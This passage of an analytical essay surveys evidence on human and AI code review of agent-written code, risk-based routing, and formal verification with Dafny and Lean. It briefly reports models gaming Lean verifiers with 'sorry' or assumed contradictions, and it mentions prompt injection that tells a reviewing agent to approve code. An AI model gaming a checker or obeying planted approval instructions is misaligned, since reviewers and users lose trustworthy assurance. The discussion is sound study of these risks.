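Chen and Stratton's data suggest the opposite. They compare firms that adopted coding agents at different times, using firms without agents to estimate what would have happened to the adopters otherwise. The November 2026 version of the paper covers 445 million work events at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Woodruff had just published an essay arguing that developers produce code faster than they can read it. He found that the new version supported his main argument but proved one of his other claims wrong.

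Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives figures from the August version, whose data end in March 2026. After firms adopted agents, the average review took 49 percent longer and pull requests received 35 percent more comments. Reviewers requested changes on about 25 percent of pull requests, up from 13 percent. The pull requests were not significantly larger than before.

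Requests for changes nearly doubled, which is the best evidence against the premise. If reviewers had coped by approving whatever arrived, these requests would have become rarer, as they did among the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed.

The rise in comments is less convincing than the rise in requested changes because AI tools were writing 23.3 percent of review comments at these firms by March 2026. If the 35 percent increase includes those comments, people may have written only about 4 percent more comments than before.

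Workload may explain the contrast with He and colleagues' company. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, agents increased pull requests by 23 percent and the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14 percent, leaving each reviewer with about 8 percent more to review. At He and colleagues' company, the load doubled. Reviewers may well push back when their load rises slightly but start approving silently when it doubles. AI review was also much less common at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, appearing on only 10.8 percent of pull requests, so it could replace less human review.

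Pipeline Mag suggests that agents submit drafts that are less finished than people's, which would explain why their changes need more corrections than human changes of the same size. Firms may also have raised their standards. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, a new rule required senior approval for AI-generated code. Only one senior person could approve changes on this engineer's project, and that person looked at the engineer's work about once a week.

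Code at that firm therefore waited for approval. The account also shows how an organisation can respond to a failure by requiring another human approval without allowing time for it. It doesn't establish that a reviewer approved the commits behind the outages, so it can't be used as an example of a defect that got past human review.

### Code written and software released

Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of tasks firms completed after adopting agents, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent, so much of the extra code did not turn into finished work.

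*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among GitHub developers. According to Pipeline Mag, its later results, from more than 500,000 developers, show that autonomous agents increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 240 percent, but projects by only 80 percent and releases by 30 percent. An earlier version, cited in *Beyond Code Generation*, covered more than 100,000 developers and found increases of 180, 50 and 30 percent.

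Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two would be needed in fixed proportions, and 0.25 is still close to that, so more code from agents adds little unless people also contribute more. They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

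Releases grew much more slowly than code, which suggests that something kept organisations from shipping everything their agents wrote. Review is a plausible cause, but testing, planning and a lack of customers can also hold code back.

A release can also contain any number of changes. A team that releases every Friday will still do so if its agents write three times as much code. With 240 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, the average release would contain about 2.6 times as many commits. A lot of unread code could therefore be reaching users in larger batches, even though the number of releases has grown slowly.

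### Whether anyone has measured the missed defects

None of these field studies directly measures the defects that reviewers missed. They count reviews, comments, delays, reverts, incidents and fixes, so a missed defect appears in the data only if someone later notices it. Even then, the researchers usually can't tell whether anyone read the faulty change before approving it.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their review times were 91 percent longer and their bug counts were 9 percent higher. Taken at face value, these figures mean far fewer bugs per pull request. The teams may have written better code, or some of their bugs may not have been found yet.

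A company could measure missed defects by having a team carefully inspect a random sample of silently approved changes before they are merged. Inspecting 200 changes of 61 lines each, the median size at He and colleagues' company in April 2026, would take about 720 person-hours at the rates Fagan gave for systems programs, or around two hours per engineer at a company with several hundred engineers. The team would not find every defect, but careful reading could have stopped the ones it did find.

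The same company could check how long its reviewers had each faulty change open. At 400 lines an hour, reading 61 lines takes about nine minutes. If most of the faulty changes were open for longer than that, the reviewers probably read them carefully and still missed the defects, in which case slowing down approvals would not solve the problem.

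## Review by other agents, and people reading only selected changes

Code review can require less reading from people if other agents read the changes, or if people read only the changes that most need human review. Meta's RADAR combines the two approaches.

### The case for handing review to agents

In June 2026, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology published *The End of Code Review*, which makes three claims:

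1. Agents can serve every goal of code review, at lower cost and higher throughput than people.
2. Having agents write the code and people review it is a dead end.
3. Human review now costs more than it is worth.

Monperrus argues that an agent can check a change against the whole program, its tests and its history, look for known kinds of vulnerability, enforce conventions, and write explanations that spread knowledge through the team. People approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their review gives no real assurance, and the queue of changes awaiting review grows as the agents get faster. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but reading the code takes her as much effort as before.

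The evidence on overload and silent approval largely supports the complaint about human review, but it doesn't show that agents review better. Monperrus presents no new data and relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs that have already been reported. It doesn't test whether agents can find unreported bugs, as a reviewer must.

Monperrus also answers several objections. A language model may approve a questionable change without flagging it, so several agents should review each change and all of them should have to agree. An attacker can hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and no known defence fully prevents this. People should still decide on architecture, on security-critical code in regulated systems, and on changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. This last exception could be very broad. At the online shop, for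 example, no agent had been told which total the owner meant when she offered free delivery.

### How many bugs review agents catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), mostly by Microsoft researchers, tests the claim about defects directly. A "lights-off" factory is one where agents write and review the code with little or no human supervision. The researchers collected bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. In half of the 1,000 tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before merging, and in the rest somebody had reported it later.

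The agent received the code as it stood at the time, along with the pull request's title and description, and listed its findings in order of severity. Nobody told it there was a bug. Three language models then judged whether any of its top five findings described the known bug.

| Model | Caught, of bugs people found before merging | Caught, of bugs people found later | Cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
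| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | $1.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | $2.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.80 |

The average for Anthropic's models rose from 47.7 percent with Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Opus 5 in about five months, and models released since July probably do better still. At three dollars each, 30 reviews a day would cost about 90 dollars, which supports Monperrus on cost.

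The agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several file types. Their odds of catching a bug were about half as high in bug fixes as in new features, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. They tend to miss bugs like the shop's outdated basket total, which is in a file the pull request doesn't touch.

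The researchers built 800 more tasks from two very large private company repositories, where only 22.8 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent, and the difference in visibility explained a fifth of the drop.

The six models in the table opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of their runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2 percent. Across all ten models in the study, agents spent about 8 percent of their steps running code and most of the rest reading and searching. Some also took written descriptions of the code as accurate. In one task from the Selenium project, a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do, but the code did something else, and every model endorsed the code.

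Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match the known bug were correct. At 30 changes a day, someone would have to sort through nearly 190 findings. The benchmark's pull requests also date from 2015 to 2026, so people must have written many of them. An agent might do better or worse at reviewing code that another agent wrote.

The researchers conclude that lights-off operation is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

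### Two studies of older review tools

The results in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,109 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, seem more discouraging. Projects merged 45 percent of the 281 pull requests that only review bots had commented on and 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. None of these pull requests had received a formal approval or a request for changes.

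A merge rate is weak evidence about defects, though. It falls when a reviewer finds a fatal flaw, but also when a maintainer loses interest in a pull request and leaves only the bots to comment. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that noisy comments led people to abandon changes, since in 60 percent of the rejected bot-only pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a serious problem. But they didn't count comments the same way for merged pull requests, where the comments might have been just as noisy.

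The paper names 13 bots, including GitHub's Copilot and several security scanners, but not the models behind them. Newer models wouldn't necessarily raise the merge rate, because a better reviewer might find more reasons to reject a change.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* measured how well an automated reviewer detects defects, but it used ChatGPT running GPT-4 in 2024. ChatGPT received each program with a one-sentence request for a detailed review. It missed some defects, such as a number converter using base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Developers who started from its review reported 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone. The extra issues were mostly minor, and the developers who had the review did not find more of the serious ones.

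In the experiment's third condition, the researchers wrote reviews listing every planted problem and told participants that a machine had produced them. Participants kept almost all of the comments, so their own reviews usually contained every planted problem. They saved no time, however, because they still had to check each comment against the code. This suggests that a much better model would overturn the result on serious defects, but perhaps not the result on time.

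### When reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20 percent of defects. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same defect, then both miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. If they always miss the same defects, both miss 20 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

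*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, they jointly miss 12 percent.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never communicate, because some defects are hard for any reviewer to find. Two agents that run on the same model also share its training, and if they read the same request, they may misread it in the same way. A review agent that reads "free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more" could easily have the same total in mind as the agent that wrote the code. Starting the review agent in a fresh conversation removes the influence of the first agent's reasoning, but the request is still ambiguous.

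The benchmark's figures allow a rough estimate of how much reviewers' misses overlap:

| Reviewers | Both or all would miss, if errors were independent | Missed in the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person and Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 18% |
| Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 40% |

A single run of GPT-5.6 Sol missed 43 percent of the bugs, and adding two more runs or using different models barely helped. This weakens the case for Monperrus's plan to rely on several agents, but the table exaggerates the problem. In both teams, another agent combined the three reviews into one list and seems to have dropped correct findings. The mixed team caught 66.8 percent of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged, while Opus 4.8 alone caught 70.0 percent.

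A stricter rule would block a change whenever any of the three agents objects. That keeps every correct finding, but also every false alarm. If each agent wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound changes and their errors are independent, the rule blocks 27 percent of them.

The person and the agent overlap much less in the bugs they catch. Adding Opus 5 to human review raises the share of bugs caught from 50 to 82 percent, and adding a person to Opus 5 raises it from 72 to 82 percent. The agent adds more, but the person still finds over a third of the bugs it misses. For a payment system, catching those bugs may well justify the reviewer's time. So the claim that human review isn't worthwhile looks too general, even if it holds for most routine changes.

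These figures depend on how the researchers built the benchmark. People caught 50 percent of the bugs because half of the tasks came from bugs caught in review, although the researchers found a similar split in the projects' histories. The benchmark omits bugs that nobody has found, and agents may miss many of those too.

The person also has to review the code independently. The human reviewers in these projects hadn't seen Opus 5's findings. In contrast, developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly looked at the places it had flagged, so *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests showing the automated review only after the person has submitted her own comments.

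### What developers report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and analysed 2,590 survey responses collected in July and August. Of the respondents, 82 percent had used AI for review. Most thought it had improved the quality of their reviews (78 percent, against 4 percent who thought it had reduced it) and their speed (68 percent, against 11 percent).

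Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with incoming changes than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that a heavy load leads people to use AI, which seems more likely than AI creating the load. AI may still help, but not enough to offset the heavier load.

Fifty-four percent of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time about relying on AI too much in their own reviews. When asked which changes in working practice had helped most, respondents most often chose requiring authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before submitting them. It makes sense for the agent's findings to reach the author first, since the author can fix the simple problems before anyone else reads the code.

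Outside Microsoft, many organisations have agents check their own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that a survey of 377 people by the publisher LeadDev put the share at 47 percent. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and so benefits if people worry about agents reviewing their own code. The figure also doesn't distinguish between an agent rereading its own work and a fresh session of the same product. Most of these organisations still use human review, since 82 percent of respondents said that developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand.

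### Reading the riskiest changes

In the same survey, 68 percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Routing by risk makes that decision for them by using a rule or a model to estimate how dangerous each change is. People then read only the most dangerous ones.

Meta's system uses a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes contain six of them and the other 9,000 contain four. A reviewer who reads the flagged changes and recognises half of the dangerous ones stops three. If she read 1,000 changes at random, she would stop an average of 0.5. The model therefore makes her reading six times as effective, but seven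 dangerous changes still get through, including four she never reads.

Meta requires more than a low score before it merges a change that nobody has read. By default, a change written by a person has to be among the safest 5 percent. Many agent-written changes come from standard prompts for jobs such as removing unused code, and if a prompt has a good record, its changes only have to be among the safest 50 percent. A good record includes no incidents in the past 60 days and few reverts. An AI reviewer then has to classify everything in the change as a safe kind of edit, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A person always reviews code that falls under financial-reporting law. Approved agent-written changes become final only after a waiting period, so that someone can still object.

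Simpler rules sort changes by the part of the program they touch. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights, database structure and interfaces that several teams share should go to an engineer who owns that area. CodeRabbit releases most low-risk changes without human review and tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves.

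Risk routing lets through defects in changes that look routine, including pairs of changes that fail only when combined. A model trained on incidents is also likely to miss defects that never cause one. The shop's missing delivery fees, for example, wouldn't crash anything or set off an alarm. If a rule sent every pricing change to a person, she would at least see the change containing that defect, though she would still have to ask which total the owner meant.

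### Reading a random sample

Reading a random 5 percent of changes catches at most 5 percent of the defects, so sampling is a poor filter. It is useful for measurement, such as checking whether low-risk changes are still low-risk after a switch to a new model. Only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

Suppose that a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen changes and finds nothing wrong. If she would notice a share *q* of the faulty ones, she can be about 95 percent confident that the faulty share is below

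3 ÷ (*n* × *q*)

After 300 clean changes, with *q* = 0.5, the limit is 2 percent. At three changes a day, she needs 100 working days to reach 300, and the agents may have changed by then. A large company could collect such a sample in a day.

Sampling is least useful for rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 would delete customers' data, a sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including such a change. Sampling also can't reveal any type of defect that the reviewer never notices, however many changes they read.

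### Fewer and smaller changes

A team can also limit how many changes come in. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher compares a growing review queue to a bathtub. If water runs in faster than it drains, a bigger tub only delays the overflow. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests, many presumably too outdated to merge. The project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust and sometimes pauses contributions.

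If the invented reviewer with 240 minutes a day cuts back from ten agents to two, she misses far fewer defects, mostly because there are fewer changes. She also has more time for each change, so the number of defects missed per change falls from 0.38 to 0.20. However, 24 changes a day no longer get made, and some of them would have fixed existing defects.

Defects get through when careful readers miss them or when reviewers overlook them because they trust the contributor. Limits based on trust also shut out newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 294 repositories that linked the rise of AI-generated contributions to an 18 percent drop in the merge rate of one-time contributors, relative to the rate estimated without that rise. Most projects have not banned AI contributions. The paper also cites a count that found 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a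 policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed such contributions and 74 percent required human involvement.

Limiting the size of each change is a milder measure. Among Microsoft's respondents, 47 percent said they encountered overly large changes at least half the time, but only 18 percent had seen their team block changes above a certain size. Both people and agents find fewer bugs per line in large changes, or miss more of them. Splitting a large change might help less than this comparison suggests, since changes that start out small are probably simpler.

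Splitting also hides some defects. If an agent divides a 600-line feature into ten pull requests, two of them may contradict each other without either looking wrong on its own. No size limit would have caught the shop's outdated basket total, because the agent changed only a few lines.

### Evidence attached to the change

A person could read the agent's reasons for thinking the code is right instead of reading the code itself. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a way to make agents record these reasons. The developer writes requirements in ordinary language, and for each one the agent has to add an evidence file to the codebase. The file states why the code meets the requirement and lists what the agent relied on, such as particular functions and tests.

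An automatic check rejects the change if an evidence file is missing or its list of inputs is out of date. When someone later edits one of the listed functions, the check fails and an agent has to go through the reasoning again. The check can't tell whether the reasoning is sound, though it could if the reasoning were a formal proof. Other agents can reread old evidence files at any time, and Matsakis expects them to find more mistakes as models improve. The ratchet in the title refers to this gradual improvement.

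Matsakis prefers this to proof for many requirements because some, such as that a warning should be "prominent", are hard to state mathematically, and because a proof can cost more than the mistake it prevents. The shop's evidence file might contain the sentence "The code compares the total before the discount with 50 euros." If the owner reads that sentence, she could spot the misunderstanding without reading any code.

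Defects get through when the explanation is wrong but convincing, or when nobody wrote down the requirement. Agents that review the work later may also believe a wrong explanation. In the Selenium task, all the models accepted a false statement about what the code did, and an evidence file is a collection of statements about what the code does. An agent asked to audit an evidence file should probably examine the code and reach its own conclusion before reading the file.

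### What reviewers want before they trust an agent's change

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests from people and from agents. About 65 percent started with less trust in agents' pull requests, and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving them.

| Respondents who said that | For people's changes | For agents' changes |
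| --- | --- | --- |
| their own reasoning through critical cases most often convinces them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| they usually block approval if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| unclear ownership is a main reason to pause a review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

They were also less willing to accept good test coverage as enough evidence when an agent wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same research group, respondents said they would spend time on an agent's pull request if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, came with evidence beyond the automatic checks, and had a responsive person behind it who would maintain the code.

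Size limits and evidence files can provide some of this, but neither makes anyone responsible for the change. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 48 percent of respondents named the person who requested the change, and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

What people say in a survey may not hold when they have many changes waiting for review. The reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed approved more of the agents' changes over time and requested corrections less often. Reasoning through critical cases also takes time that reviewers lack. An agent could shorten the work by listing the cases where the request is ambiguous and what the code does in each. The shop's owner would then only have to say whether a customer with 52 euros of goods and a discount code should pay for delivery.

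## Specifications that a machine can check

The shop's owner should have to say only once whether a customer with 52 euros of goods and a discount code pays for delivery. A developer can record her answer in a form that lets a program check every later change against it, whichever agent writes the change. People could then read the specification instead of the code, if the specification is shorter and changes less often than the code, the checker can be trusted, and the specification matches what the owner wanted. The first two conditions depend heavily on the tools, which have improved a lot in the past year.

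### Prose and formal requirements

Many developers already give their agents a file of written requirements. The shop's file might say, "Delivery is free on orders of 50 euros or more." An agent will usually try to follow this requirement, but no program can decide whether the code satisfies it, because it doesn't specify which total must reach 50 euros.

A machine-checkable specification leaves nothing to interpret:

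for every basket *b* and discount code *d*, delivery(*b*, *d*) = 0 exactly when paid(*b*, *d*) ≥ 50

Here "paid" is the price of the goods after the discount. A program can now check whether the code matches the formula. Matsakis's evidence files are partly machine-checkable, since a program can check only that they are present and up to date.

### Five ways to check a bank transfer

Machine-checkable specifications range from a few words about data types to a long mathematical theorem, and passing the check means something different for each. Take a short program that moves money between two bank accounts:

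```
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    source_balance = source.balance
    target_balance = target.balance
    source.balance = source_balance - amount
    target.balance = target_balance + amount
```

If Ann has 100 euros and Ben has 50, a transfer of 30 from Ann to Ben leaves them with 70 and 80. But if Ann enters her own account as the target, the program reads her balance of 100 twice, writes 70, and then overwrites the 70 with 130, so she gains 30 euros.

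**Types.** A type states what kind of value something is. A type checker reads the code without running it and confirms that `source` and `target` are always accounts and that `amount` is always a number. This rules out some mistakes for every possible input, such as adding a customer's name to a balance, but it can't catch a balance of 130 that should be 100, because both are numbers. Some type systems catch more mistakes. For example, the compiler for the Rust language won't let a function receive two changeable references to the same account, so it would reject Ann's transfer in this form. But if the program looks accounts up by number, the compiler can't tell that the two account numbers are equal.

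**Example tests.** The transfer from Ann to Ben is a good test, and the program passes it, but this shows only that this one transfer works. Testing a transfer from an account to itself would reveal the fault immediately, but a developer who thought of that case would probably have written the code differently.

For a **property-based test**, the developer states a property that should always hold, such as "the total of all balances is unchanged", and a testing tool checks it on many random inputs. Whether the tool finds the self-transfer fault depends on how it chooses accounts. It never will if it creates two new accounts for every run. If it draws both from a pool of five, one run in five transfers money from an account to itself, and the chance that 100 runs all miss the fault is about one in five billion. With a pool of a million accounts, 100 runs have only a 0.01 percent chance of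 finding it. Fuzzing is a related technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs, usually to see whether it crashes.

**Model checking.** A model checker tries every possibility in a simplified version of the system. With three accounts, balances from 0 to 5 euros and amounts from 1 to 5, there are at most 9,720 transfers to try, and the faulty ones are among them. If the check passes, the property holds everywhere in the model, but the real program may differ from the model or fail only with larger numbers.

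**Proof.** A proof shows that the property holds for every account, balance and amount the specification allows. No such proof exists for the program above, and a failed attempt at one leads to the case where the two accounts are the same.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Ann's transfer to herself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types | Values are always of the right kind | Usually missed |
| Example test | The chosen case works | Missed unless someone thought of it |
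| Property-based test | The property held for every input tried | Found if the inputs include it |
| Model checking | The property holds throughout the model | Found if the model allows it |
| Proof | The property holds for every permitted input | Found |

The order is approximate. A type check, like a proof, covers every input, but it usually establishes much less about each one than a good test does.

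Model checkers are particularly useful when several operations run at once. Suppose Ann has 100 euros and two transfers start at the same moment, one sending 30 to Ben and one sending 20 to Cara. Both read Ann's balance as 100. The first sets it to 70, then the second sets it to 80, so the bank has paid out 50 euros but charged Ann only 20. This is called a race condition, and a proof about one transfer at a time would not reveal it.

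### How Dafny finds the fault

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program that accepts code only if a proof shows that it meets its specification. The specification of the transfer could begin like this:

```
method Transfer(source: Account, target: Account, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= source.balance
  modifies source, target
  ensures source.balance + target.balance
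       == old(source.balance) + old(target.balance)
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the transfer. The `ensures` lines give the postcondition, which must hold afterwards, and `old` refers to values before the transfer. A method that did nothing would satisfy this specification, so a complete one would also require the target account to gain the amount if it differs from the source account.

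*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny then translates the code and its specification into an intermediate language called Boogie, turns the result into logical formulas, and passes them to Z3, a program that solves such formulas. In effect, Z3 searches for values that satisfy the precondition and are consistent with the code's steps but break the postcondition.

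Call the two accounts *s* and *t*, their balances before the transfer *B*(*s*) and *B*(*t*), and the amount *a*. The code first sets *s* to *B*(*s*) − *a* and then sets *t* to *B*(*t*) + *a*. If the accounts are different, the new total is

(*B*(*s*) − *a*) + (*B*(*t*) + *a*) = *B*(*s*) + *B*(*t*)

which is what the postcondition demands. If they are the same account, the second step overwrites the first and leaves *B*(*s*) + *a*. The postcondition then requires

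2*B*(*s*) + 2*a* = 2*B*(*s*)

which is true only if *a* is 0. A balance of 100 and an amount of 30 give 260 on one side and 200 on the other, so Dafny rejects the program.

An agent can fix the code by reading the target's balance after reducing the source's. Ann's account then goes from 100 to 70 and back to 100. Z3 can rule out every counterexample to the new version because it works with the symbols *B*(*s*) and *a* instead of trying numbers one at a time.

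The agent could also add a precondition that the accounts must differ. Dafny would then accept the original code, but it would require proof at each call to `Transfer` that the accounts are different. The fault might move to unverified code, such as the web page where Ann types in the account number. So anyone who relies on the specification has to read the preconditions as well as the promises.

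Loops are harder to verify because someone usually has to give Z3 an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Z3 can also run out of time, and Dafny then rejects code that may be correct. The agent has to try again, but the timeout doesn't let a defect through.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. Its users construct a proof, by hand or with automated tools, rather than asking a solver whether a formula holds. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel can stay small because checking a proof doesn't require the clever search that may be needed to find one. Rocq, formerly Coq, works similarly.

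This division of labour suits language models. As Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent must try again. Agents at Anthropic recently wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, using about six billion tokens. Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem follows, because Lean checked it. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and another program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematics library.

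The last two checks matter because an agent could otherwise add axioms that let it prove anything, or replace the statement with one that is easier to prove. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report similar tricks. Some models used `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof, and some told the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Automatic checks can forbid both, but only if someone thinks to add them.

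### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verified result to hold. For the bank transfer, it includes:

- the verifier, which means the translation to Boogie and the Z3 solver for Dafny, or the kernel for Lean
- the compiler that turns the verified code into machine instructions
- the runtime, which manages memory and files while the program runs, and any other unverified code the transfer depends on
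- the assumptions about the environment, for example that no other transfer interferes and that the computer's memory works
- the build process, which has to deliver the code that the verifier accepted.

De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean in February 2026, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. He quotes the reaction "This was not expected to be possible yet." One of the main theorems about the converted library, lean-zip, states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

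*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. They made more than 105 million attempts and found no memory faults in the verified code. Claude called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

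But Claude found two faults elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems. If a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is too large to fit and wraps around to 23. The program then writes far more data than the reserved memory can hold, a kind of fault attackers often exploit.

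The results support the premise that the checker can be trusted, since nothing Claude found contradicted a theorem. They are less reassuring for someone who wants to install lean-zip, because its unverified part can still crash. Fuzzers are also much better at finding crashes than at detecting wrong answers. According to the blogger, an earlier test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, gave a similar result, with bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

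Developers can rely less on the trusted base by checking each proof with several independent kernels, or by removing parts of the base. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and note that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Two kernels could still share a bug if their developers made the same mistake. Developers don't need to trust the compiler if they prove properties of the machine instructions it produces. According to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), such proofs can also cover programs in many languages without a separate model of each language.

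Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers the remaining trusted base huge even then, since it includes models of the processor and the Linux operating system. Keles also finds bug reports more convincing than proofs, because anyone can reproduce a reported failure, while a proof is a claim about every possible input that a mistake in a definition or a model can undermine. People used to trust the few verified systems partly because experts had reviewed them and built on them for years. Keles roughly guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, and experts can't give all of it the same attention.

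### How much people still have to read

A reviewer has to read every code change, but after reading a specification once, she only has to read the rules that change. Suppose the online shop has 60 formal rules and the invented reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one properly. The first reading takes her 600 minutes, or two and a half of her reviewing days. If two rules change per day after that, she spends 20 minutes a day reading them, whether ten agents submit 30 code changes or twenty agents submit 60.

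If a person had to read for three seconds per minute of agent work instead of 30, the maximum number of agents they could supervise (the fan-out) would rise from 3 to 21.

Agents that speed up a program, repair bugs or translate it into another language can work for months against the same specification, because their changes leave its rules alone. Agents that add features need new rules, and someone has to read them. Human reading therefore grows with the number of requirements instead of the number of lines of code, but enough agents building new features could still create a lot of requirements to read.

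The number of lines per requirement varies even more. Category Labs, a blockchain company, proved that any transaction its network accepts will be able to pay its fees when it runs. That property can be stated in a sentence, although the system behind it is complicated. Sorting, compression and encryption also have short specifications compared with the code that does them quickly.

Erfan and colleagues give a less favourable example, a program that counts how many whole numbers from 0 to *L* make a quadratic formula divisible by *d*. The specification has to define powers, restrict the inputs and describe the set of numbers to count, while the code is a loop that checks each number and counts those that qualify. A person who understood the specification would have little trouble understanding the loop. Erfan and colleagues note that even a simple method can need more lines of formal annotation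 than of executable code.

Some of those annotations only help the verifier. The reviewer can skip loop invariants and proofs, just as she can skip the code, because verification fails if one of them is wrong. The operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof in 2009, according to Kleppmann, but nobody needs to read the proof to benefit from it. The proof does have to be updated when the code changes, which used to take scarce experts and now takes mostly computing time.

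A one-line formal rule can replace a search through every file that handles prices. The shop's delivery rule might be a single line of code that compares the total with 50, and the formal rule is no shorter, but other code also affects the result. Another rule might be that a customer always pays the price of her goods minus her discount. To prove it, an agent would have to show that the basket's stored total is never out of date. That is false in the program where the function `total` kept the old price, so the proof would fail even though that function was in a file the agent hadn't touched.

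At the other extreme, nobody can write the requirements down precisely. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, which can be designed from guidelines but not from a formula. A developer could prove that the shop's checkout button charges the right amount, but would still have to look at the page to see whether customers can find the button.

The premise that specifications are shorter than code and change less often therefore holds best for the inner parts of software, such as compression or cryptography, which have stable purposes and complicated code. It is least convincing for new features and for whatever users see. Business rules fall in between because they are short but can change often. A shop, for example, may change its discounts every week.

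### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

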